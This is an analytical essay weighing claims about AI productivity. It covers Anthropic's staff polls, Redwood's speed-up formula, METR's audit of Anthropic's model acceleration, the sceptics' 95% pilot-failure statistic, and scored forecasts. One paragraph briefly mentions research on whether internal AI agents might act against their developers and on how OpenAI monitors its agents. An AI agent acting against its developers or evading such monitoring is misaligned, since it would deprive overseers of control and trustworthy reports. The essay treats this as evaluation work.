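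Delay is a reasonable explanation, but it can be used to excuse any disappointing result unless someone says when the gains should appear. We can't tell from the history of computers when that would be for AI, and that history doesn't show that every widely used technology eventually brings a large gain.

A third possibility is that the gains are already here but the usual figures don't capture them. Official statistics count an idle hour at work as an hour worked, so less tiring days don't appear as higher productivity. Better service can also go unmeasured if customers pay the same price for it. These hidden gains are probably real, but there is little sign that they are huge. The app-store figures don't rely on prices or company accounts, and people still did not use more new software when its supply grew.

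All three explanations can be partly true. For the chatbots and early agents that people used up to 2025, small average gains are enough to explain most of what researchers found in pay records and company surveys. AI changed much more of the work of programmers who use agents heavily, and for them the later steps in making software matter more than infrequent use of the tools.

Later data could help distinguish between the first two explanations. In the winter of 2025–26, finance chiefs predicted that AI would raise their revenue per worker by 1.8% in 2026, up from the gain of about 0.6% that their answers implied for 2025. If their next answers about revenue and jobs again imply about 0.6%, the case for a one-year delay will be much weaker. A figure near 1.8% would support the case for a delay, though better AI agents could produce the same increase without one.

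## Have AI companies' claims about their own staff survived outside checks?

Most of the people in those surveys and pay records used AI lightly. Staff at AI companies use it far more and report the largest gains. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it has published several figures about its own staff and let outsiders examine some of the evidence. Outside checks support its claim that AI is speeding up its research, but they have not confirmed any of its staff's estimates of how many times more productive AI makes them. In one important case, METR thought Anthropic's public statement was too low.

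### From 16 people to 130

Anthropic published the first of these figures with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Sixteen employees estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output. In the same month Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%. Both estimates could be right if he meant the company's overall progress and the employees meant their own work.

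Anthropic also used its staff survey in a risk report to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, so modest answers helped its case. In its May review, METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and its overly coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later tests and because nobody had reported the model automating research in any key field.

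Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people from the company's research teams, who already had a stronger model called Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This was twice the previous figure. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

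When the company first announced the fourfold figure in April, it gave few details of the poll. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a reply from a nonprofit that studies AI safety, lists several things that "productivity uplift" could mean. For a fourfold gain, they come to roughly this:

| Measure | What a fourfold gain would mean |
|---|---|
| Faster staff | AI is worth as much as having everyone do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast |
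| More staff | AI is worth as much as having four times as many similar people |
| Current work | Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI |
| Share of work | AI did three-quarters of the work |

Redwood Research thinks the most useful measure for forecasting AI progress is how much faster AI makes staff. This is also the most demanding measure, because four people rarely achieve in one day what one person achieves in four days. Redwood guessed that AI made staff about 1.55 times faster overall and 1.75 times faster in research engineering. It thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than 4. This is a low-confidence guess, so it gives some reason to doubt the fourfold figure but is too weak to replace it.

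According to Anthropic's later account of the poll, respondents had to think of projects they would have done anyway, which should exclude things like the unrequested dashboard in the first section. But they could still have been judging how much they produced rather than its value, and they still had to imagine working without AI.

Redwood also estimated how much a given gain would speed up AI development:

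speed of algorithmic research = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour here means how much faster AI makes the staff, and computing power means the amount available for their experiments. If labour rises fourfold and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two-thirds of AI progress to this research and the rest to bigger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. To double overall progress, AI would have to make staff 5.3 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood also finds a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those values, a fourfold rise in labour would make overall progress 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast.

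Anthropic had written that doubling progress would require roughly ten times the fourfold gain it observed, which would mean staff who were 40 times as fast. Redwood was very sceptical of this claim. One possible explanation for it, which Redwood also suggests, is that the poll mostly captured impressions. If so, Anthropic was not treating the fourfold figure as a literal measure of how much faster its staff worked.

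### Eight times as much code

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere, the article uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline for the eightfold figure. That implies a larger increase, because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, pointed out that nobody had audited the figures and that Anthropic had filed to go public only days earlier.

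Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, which cut those errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But the company didn't save four years of an engineer's time, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to the work.

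METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated in July what the eightfold increase meant for research. His simplest estimate, described in the first section, was that each researcher's total output had risen by a factor of 2.8 if the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

The estimated rise in total output depends little on whether extra code can replace other research work. If it is a poor replacement, researchers will move most of their time to other work, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. The time this frees for other work raises total output by a factor of 2.75. If code is a very good replacement, researchers will spend nearly all day coding, so AI needs to make coding only 4.2 times as fast, and total output rises by a factor of 3.07.

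The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, ten programmers did some tasks with AI allowed and some without, and they wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when it was allowed. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same work, which is Kwa's central estimate, the real increase in code is only 4.4 times. If AI also helps more with unimportant code, the estimated gain in research output falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 times. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more of the increase, because code per person jumped from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old level in a single quarter, and the newer model didn't seem much wordier than the one before.

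Researchers may also write code of little value because it is easy or fun to write. Kwa says METR staff have made a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and once redid all the statistics in a project for a single check. He settled on a gain of about 2.5 times. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. His estimate falls between Redwood's 1.55 and the fourfold median in the March poll, though it covers a later period than either.

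### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR began a much more thorough check in August, asking whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, but did not time anyone at work.

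The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reports METR's conclusion that the models had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

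*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only uncertainty from error in each model's score, not from the choice of models or method. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the result was 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

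Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause.

METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, the rate without AI would then have been about 1.2. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. But another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff had no consensus.

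Critics have proposed other explanations for the acceleration. nostalgebraist (2024) discusses METR's result in a recent entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun that year. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents, because they were still too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may simply have been getting the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

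This explanation is compatible with the 1.9, but it would mean that most of what METR attributes to AI had other causes. It fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. METR thinks AI has mattered more since then, but according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgement, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is better.

Progress may instead have jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support this but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well. There are too few models to tell a doubling from a jump followed by a smaller acceleration.

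### What a doubling implies about the staff

The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported came from informal polls in October on Slack, the company's messaging system. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. It does not conflict with a mere doubling of progress, as the first section explained. Redwood's formula, run backwards, gives the staff speed-up that each of METR's results would imply:

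| METR's analysis | Acceleration of progress | Implied speed-up of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 11.6 |

These figures assume that AI caused the whole acceleration, that computing power kept growing as before, and that Redwood's exponents are right. Cotra's estimate of about ten times is higher than 4.7 mainly because she gives labour a little less weight and allows for discoveries becoming harder to find as research speeds up. METR's assessment therefore makes a large gain for Anthropic's researchers more likely, but the twelvefold figure could still be nearly right or many times too high.

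### The redactions and METR's ties

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and, Brinsa reports, acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check.

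METR's staff had full access to the redacted material, so the redactions could not have misled them, but their estimates still ranged widely. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

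METR has ties to the companies it examines. It is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also needs the companies' permission to do such work again, and it acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticised the redactions.

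Anthropic had even more control over some of METR's other publications. In September, METR (2026) summarised its tests of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text before METR approved it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

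These ties are less worrying because METR does not usually agree with Anthropic. In May it called the company's evidence inadequate, and in November it criticised a public statement as an underestimate. But both could benefit from the doubling. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and METR's work on dangerous AI matters more if AI is advancing quickly.

### The incentive to understate

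A company that sells AI usually gains from a high productivity figure, but a low one is more convenient when a high one would trigger its own safety rules. Anthropic's rules set a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra explains that the company crosses it if overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Crossing the threshold raises harder questions about whether the company's precautions are good enough.

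Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) noted that the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks.

METR later read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". By METR's calculation, one leading indicator in the private version implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

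Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying publicly that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

So the public statement was misleadingly firm, but it was not a lie, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two. Anthropic is also unlikely to have been determined to hide the higher possibility, because it showed METR the private version. The company may have wanted to avoid crossing the line, or it may have preferred to give its central estimate rather than discuss its doubts. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report covered events only up to 15 July, so an estimate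 just under two could have been out of date when readers saw it.

By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

This is only one case, and nobody outside Anthropic knows why it chose those words. But it means readers can't correct every insider's figure by lowering it, and first need to know what the figure was for. In April, Anthropic published the fourfold estimate of staff productivity together with a statement that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall progress. Both statements could be true, but the first was more useful for advertising and the second for reassurance.

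### OpenAI and Google

The other large AI companies have made similar claims, with much less outside checking. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, described in the first section, comes from its own records. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. Neither figure measures a productivity gain. AI's share of the code would be half if people wrote half as much as before and the total stayed the same, but also if people wrote as much as before and the total doubled.

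Outside evaluators have studied AI companies from the inside, but they haven't measured how much faster the staff work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that looked at whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR and Redwood later spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its agents. The best evidence on Google's staff is still the company's own 2024 trial, which estimated a time saving of 21% with much older tools. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that he supported giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, which would make a study like the one at Anthropic possible.

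### Why the gains may not travel

Even if Anthropic's researchers really are several times as productive, other workers may gain much less, because an AI laboratory does an unusual amount of work that a computer can check. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small model. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. A computer can measure whether each change speeds up the program, so the model can try hundreds and keep the good ones. A hospital manager trying to improve how patients are discharged can't test hundreds of versions overnight, and may need months to find out whether one worked.

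METR's result has the same limit because it concerns well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but says it is unclear how well it applies to more complex real-world work.

Staff at AI companies also have better tools, including models that the public cannot yet buy. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says the companies run their models with vastly more computing power than outsiders do. An employer who pays for every hour of an agent's time would have to decide which tasks were worth the cost. Anthropic's staff also know unusually well how its models behave, and they can ask the developers when something goes wrong.

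Anthropic nevertheless writes that a company of 100 people "can increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one", but gives no measurements from such a company. The article's evidence comes from Anthropic itself and from benchmarks. Executives reported small average gains last winter, which do not suggest that tenfold gains were common outside Anthropic.

An AI laboratory may gain less from AI than other workplaces in one respect, because its researchers may have to wait for computing power to run an experiment, however quickly they prepare it. A freelance web designer doesn't have that delay and, if clients are waiting, can spend most of the time that AI saves on the next job.

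## Are the sceptics biased too, and whose forecasts came closer?

Critics of AI also have interests to protect. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, have a podcast and a book, *The AI Con*, based on the claim that AI is oversold. If language models doubled most people's productivity, both would lose some standing and probably some of their audience. A book earns much less than shares in an AI company, but a reputation can be just as hard to give up. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have less to lose, because their book, *AI Snake Oil*, mainly attacks software sold as able to predict people's behaviour. Programmers, translators and journalists may also want to believe that AI can't do their jobs.

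The earlier calculation for an interested witness also applies to critics. Suppose a committed critic would criticise a tool with probability 0.95 if it brings no large gain and 0.70 if it brings one. The critic's disapproval would lower a listener's belief in a large gain only from 50% to 42%, while praise would raise it to 86%. So a listener learns little from hearing that someone who co-wrote *The AI Con* dislikes a new chatbot.

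But a critic with something to gain can still make a good argument. Good Judgment sells predictions by unusually accurate people known as superforecasters, so it had a business to defend when a research institute announced that several AI models were now statistically indistinguishable from them. The company's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing models that keep improving with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The objection was fair, and a contest in which current models and people forecast at the same time can address it. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. These were not Good Judgment's own forecasters, so the company could still be right about its best people.

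### The case against the promoters

Bender's most useful idea for judging productivity is her objection to "citations to the future". She told KQED that people excuse AI's faults by pointing to what it will do later, though nobody would judge a car that does 35 miles to the gallon by a later model that will do 50. By her reasoning, an employer should ask what today's tools do for its staff.

Bender also objects to language models themselves, which she describes as systems that model which bits of words go with which others, so they can produce plausible text without having anything to communicate. She accepts some automatic transcription, because the user can check the result, but sees no reasonable uses for chatbots. Even leaving aside their harm to workers and the environment, she thinks they keep people from judging sources for themselves and from talking to one another.

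The rule about the future is sound, but it means critics must judge the agents of late 2026 by what they do, not by the faults of earlier chatbots. Bender's other objections have less to do with productivity. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on whether the model that wrote it understands anything. Someone could also agree that chatbots isolate people and still expect the technology to raise output.

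Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the models are improving quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes better models from useful products, and useful products from widespread adoption, which they expect to take decades. Their argument implies fast progress on benchmarks and slow change in the economy, which fits the small average effects found so far in pay records and company surveys.

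It also goes out of date more slowly than a list of chatbot mistakes. Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between Narayanan and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, gives the example of a chatbot playing rock-paper-scissors. It types its move first, loses every round and concludes that its opponent must be good at reading robot minds. A newer model might avoid this mistake, but a hospital would still need time to reorganise its work around AI.

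*Russell's Teapot*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of its 2026 working paper, puts the burden of proof on AI's promoters. The philosopher Bertrand Russell pointed out that nobody could disprove that a china teapot orbited the sun, if it was too small for any telescope to see, but that this was no reason to believe in it. The institute's economist thinks chief executives' predictions of superintelligence are similar, because the executives keep saying it is coming soon however many predictions fail.

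To assess productivity, the INET economist uses Anthropic's own data, which show that AI is hardly used in about 40% of US occupations and is used for at most 15% of the tasks in another 29%. Economists in a recent survey expected AI to add about 0.2 percentage points to US productivity growth in 2030. Using a similar estimate, the INET economist calculates that AI will add $2.9 trillion to US output from 2025 to 2035, compared with $4.5 trillion of industry investment.

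These figures are good evidence against an enormous gain soon, but weaker evidence against large gains later. Current use doesn't limit future use, and the $2.9 trillion excludes anything the investments produce after 2035. Russell's argument applies only to claims that nobody can test, but an employer can test a promise that AI will double the output of its support staff within a year. Anyone who confidently predicts that the gains will stay small also needs evidence.

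Some of INET's other evidence comes from companies with a stake in the subject. In a survey by Section, 40% of ordinary office workers said AI saved them no time, while 43% of executives said it saved them more than eight hours a week. In another, by WalkMe, workers reported losing eight hours a week to cleaning up after AI. Section sells AI training and WalkMe sells software that helps staff use other software, so both benefit if companies think AI is disappointing but fixable. Both surveys also rely on self-reports, which can be too high or too low.

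### Where the 95% came from

The best-known sceptical statistic, that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail, has similar problems. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, published in the summer of 2025 by NANDA, a project based at the MIT Media Lab. The report drew on a review of about 300 public AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences. An early news story, Fortune's *MIT report* (2025), instead described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

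A custom AI tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. This was another self-report, with no comparison group.

Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the headline's arithmetic was also wrong. Out of every 100 companies, about 80 had never piloted a custom AI tool. Of the 20 that had, five reported success within six months, a success rate of 25%. The headline's 5% came from counting the 80 companies that never ran a pilot as failures. It also left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which nearly 40% of the organisations said they had deployed.

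Even the 25% is very uncertain. If the percentages came from the 52 organisations interviewed, only about ten had run pilots, and two or three of those had succeeded. Three successes in ten pilots would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The technology analyst Raynovich (2025) complained in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* of obvious flaws in the data and said the document was hard to get.

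*The GenAI Divide* did come from people with something to promote. It blamed the failures largely on tools that don't learn or remember, and recommended agents that do. According to Wiblin, all its authors were developing or selling the kind of technology they recommended. One of them, Ramesh Raskar, founded NANDA, which Raskar and Gorskikh (2026), in *The Agentic Web and the Bazaar Era of AI*, describe as developing protocols that let AI agents find one another, communicate and coordinate. On its web page, MIT Media Lab's *Nanda*, the project now asks sponsors for $50,000 per research theme and offers them the chance to publish a white paper with the team, though these terms may not have applied in 2025.

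So the sceptics' favourite figure came from people promoting a newer kind of AI, who stood to gain if existing tools looked disappointing. They didn't necessarily make it up, but the sample and the definition of success are too weak for anyone to rely on it.

Many people relied on it anyway. 80,000 Hours lists *Forbes*, Axios, *The Hill* and *Harvard Business Review* among the outlets that repeated the claim. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) describes traders who took it as a verdict on all of AI and sold shares. Hanna cited it on KQED's podcast as a sign that companies were getting little value from AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another prominent critic, used it in a *New York Times* article, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

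MIT's name probably helped the 95% claim gain acceptance. In *How 95% escaped into the world*, Azhar and Petrovic (2026) tried to find out what the claim was based on after hearing executives and investors use it in their decisions. They cite Toby Stuart, a business professor, who uses the episode to show how prestige can turn a weak claim into an accepted truth. If an AI company had used the same sample to announce that 95% of pilots succeed, the critics would probably have examined it much more closely.

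People can also overstate a sound result. Writing in late 2026 that AI slows programmers down by 19% applies METR's measurement of 16 experts in early 2025 to all programmers today. Citing the 18% time saving among returning programmers in METR's second trial as proof of a speed gain would also be an overstatement, since METR itself calls that result unreliable. An accurate headline about either trial would have to include the date, the kind of programmer and the uncertainty.

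### Eighteen months of forecasts

Forecasts let us check enthusiasts and sceptics against what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored the previous 18 months of predictions. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress, that AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

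| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in late 2024) | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

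The progress in mathematics also counts against INET's description of language models as "retrieval and plagiarism machines". The problem in the table is a Millennium Prize problem, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. None of these problems had a known solution to copy. However, this is little evidence for or against INET's prediction of small productivity gains.

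Todd has an interest in this conclusion too. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, and in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Critics accused him of believing company hype, so he benefits if the hype proves too cautious. But he lists his own mistakes, and others can check most of the figures.

In a separate study, enthusiasts didn't consistently underestimate progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed predictions for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom had come through social media and an AI newsletter. Half of the 421 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for a test of fixing software bugs (88%, compared with an actual score of 81%) and too low for a test of cybersecurity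 (62%, compared with 82%).

They did underestimate sales. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have produced a forecast of only about $19 billion.

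Epoch AI also compared survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group predicted higher benchmark scores, but their predictions were no more accurate.

Todd's verdict that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic is generous. He says readers would have done well to assume that anything the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. A delay at the upper end means waiting three times as long as promised, which is a serious error for an employer deciding how many people to hire.

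AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website with no named author, is much harsher. By September it had reached verdicts on five prominent predictions and judged only one correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The ones it judged wrong included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

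The two scorers may disagree partly because they treat lateness differently. If a leader predicts something within six months and it happens after nine months, the website would record a miss, while Todd would call the leader a little too optimistic. The website also picks the most publicised predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Five cases are too few to judge an industry.

### What the forecasts leave out

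Most of the questions Todd scored are about benchmarks or revenue, which don't measure productivity. Cautious forecasts were more accurate on the economic questions closest to productivity. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says there has been none.

Business respondents also expected AI to reduce their workforces sooner than it did. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 32% of respondents a year earlier had expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. Only about half that share now reported a reduction, yet 39% expected one in the year ahead. Eight in ten also said that AI had improved their own productivity. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, but that doesn't explain why it would publish a forecast that was about twice as high as the outcome.

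Revenue is a better guide than benchmarks to whether people find AI useful, but it partly reflects what buyers hope for. If 1,000 companies each pay $100,000 for coding agents because they fear falling behind, the seller has $100 million in revenue before any of them knows whether its programmers have become more productive. The revenue would be stronger evidence of usefulness if most of the companies renewed after a year. But customers who overestimate the time they save will renew too, and most of the programmers in METR's first trial kept using the tool that had slowed them down.

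Revenue can also understate the benefit, since a programmer who pays $200 a month may gain far more than that. INET argues that flat monthly fees don't cover the cost of running the models. If so, sales show that customers think the tools are worth the price, but not that they are worth what they cost to run. $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of US GDP, so AI companies can beat every sales forecast before an effect is visible in national output.

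### Knowledge or luck?

Company leaders may have come closer than most forecasters because they knew more. They see new models months before the public and know how their sales are growing. But they also profit when investors expect rapid progress, and anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look well informed during a boom. A reader commenting on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* compared trusting AI executives' timelines to trusting tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco.

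Their record looks worse over a longer period. INET points out that Silicon Valley's leaders repeatedly promised that self-driving cars, augmented reality and humanoid robots were about to arrive. Many of those promises came from different people, but they had the same incentive. If the technology industry's optimism is mostly salesmanship, we would expect its forecasts to look accurate for some technologies and inaccurate for others, and AI since early 2025 would be one of the cases where they look accurate.

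We can't tell from the last 18 months whether company leaders' forecasts reflected knowledge or self-interest, because both pointed towards rapid progress. Much better evidence of knowledge would be a leader correctly predicting a disappointing year for the company's own models, or predicting which abilities would improve quickly and which would not. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, came close to the second kind of prediction in July 2025, when he was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". But Schmidt also predicts an "intelligence explosion" around 2030, so he may expect rapid progress everywhere.

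Any inside knowledge leaders have probably also helps them more in predicting models than in predicting workplaces. According to INET, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has said that agents could replace every white-collar job within 18 months. He may learn from early access to a model whether it can draft a contract, but he learns much less about whether a law firm will reorganise its work, who will check the draft, and how many more contracts the firm's clients will want.
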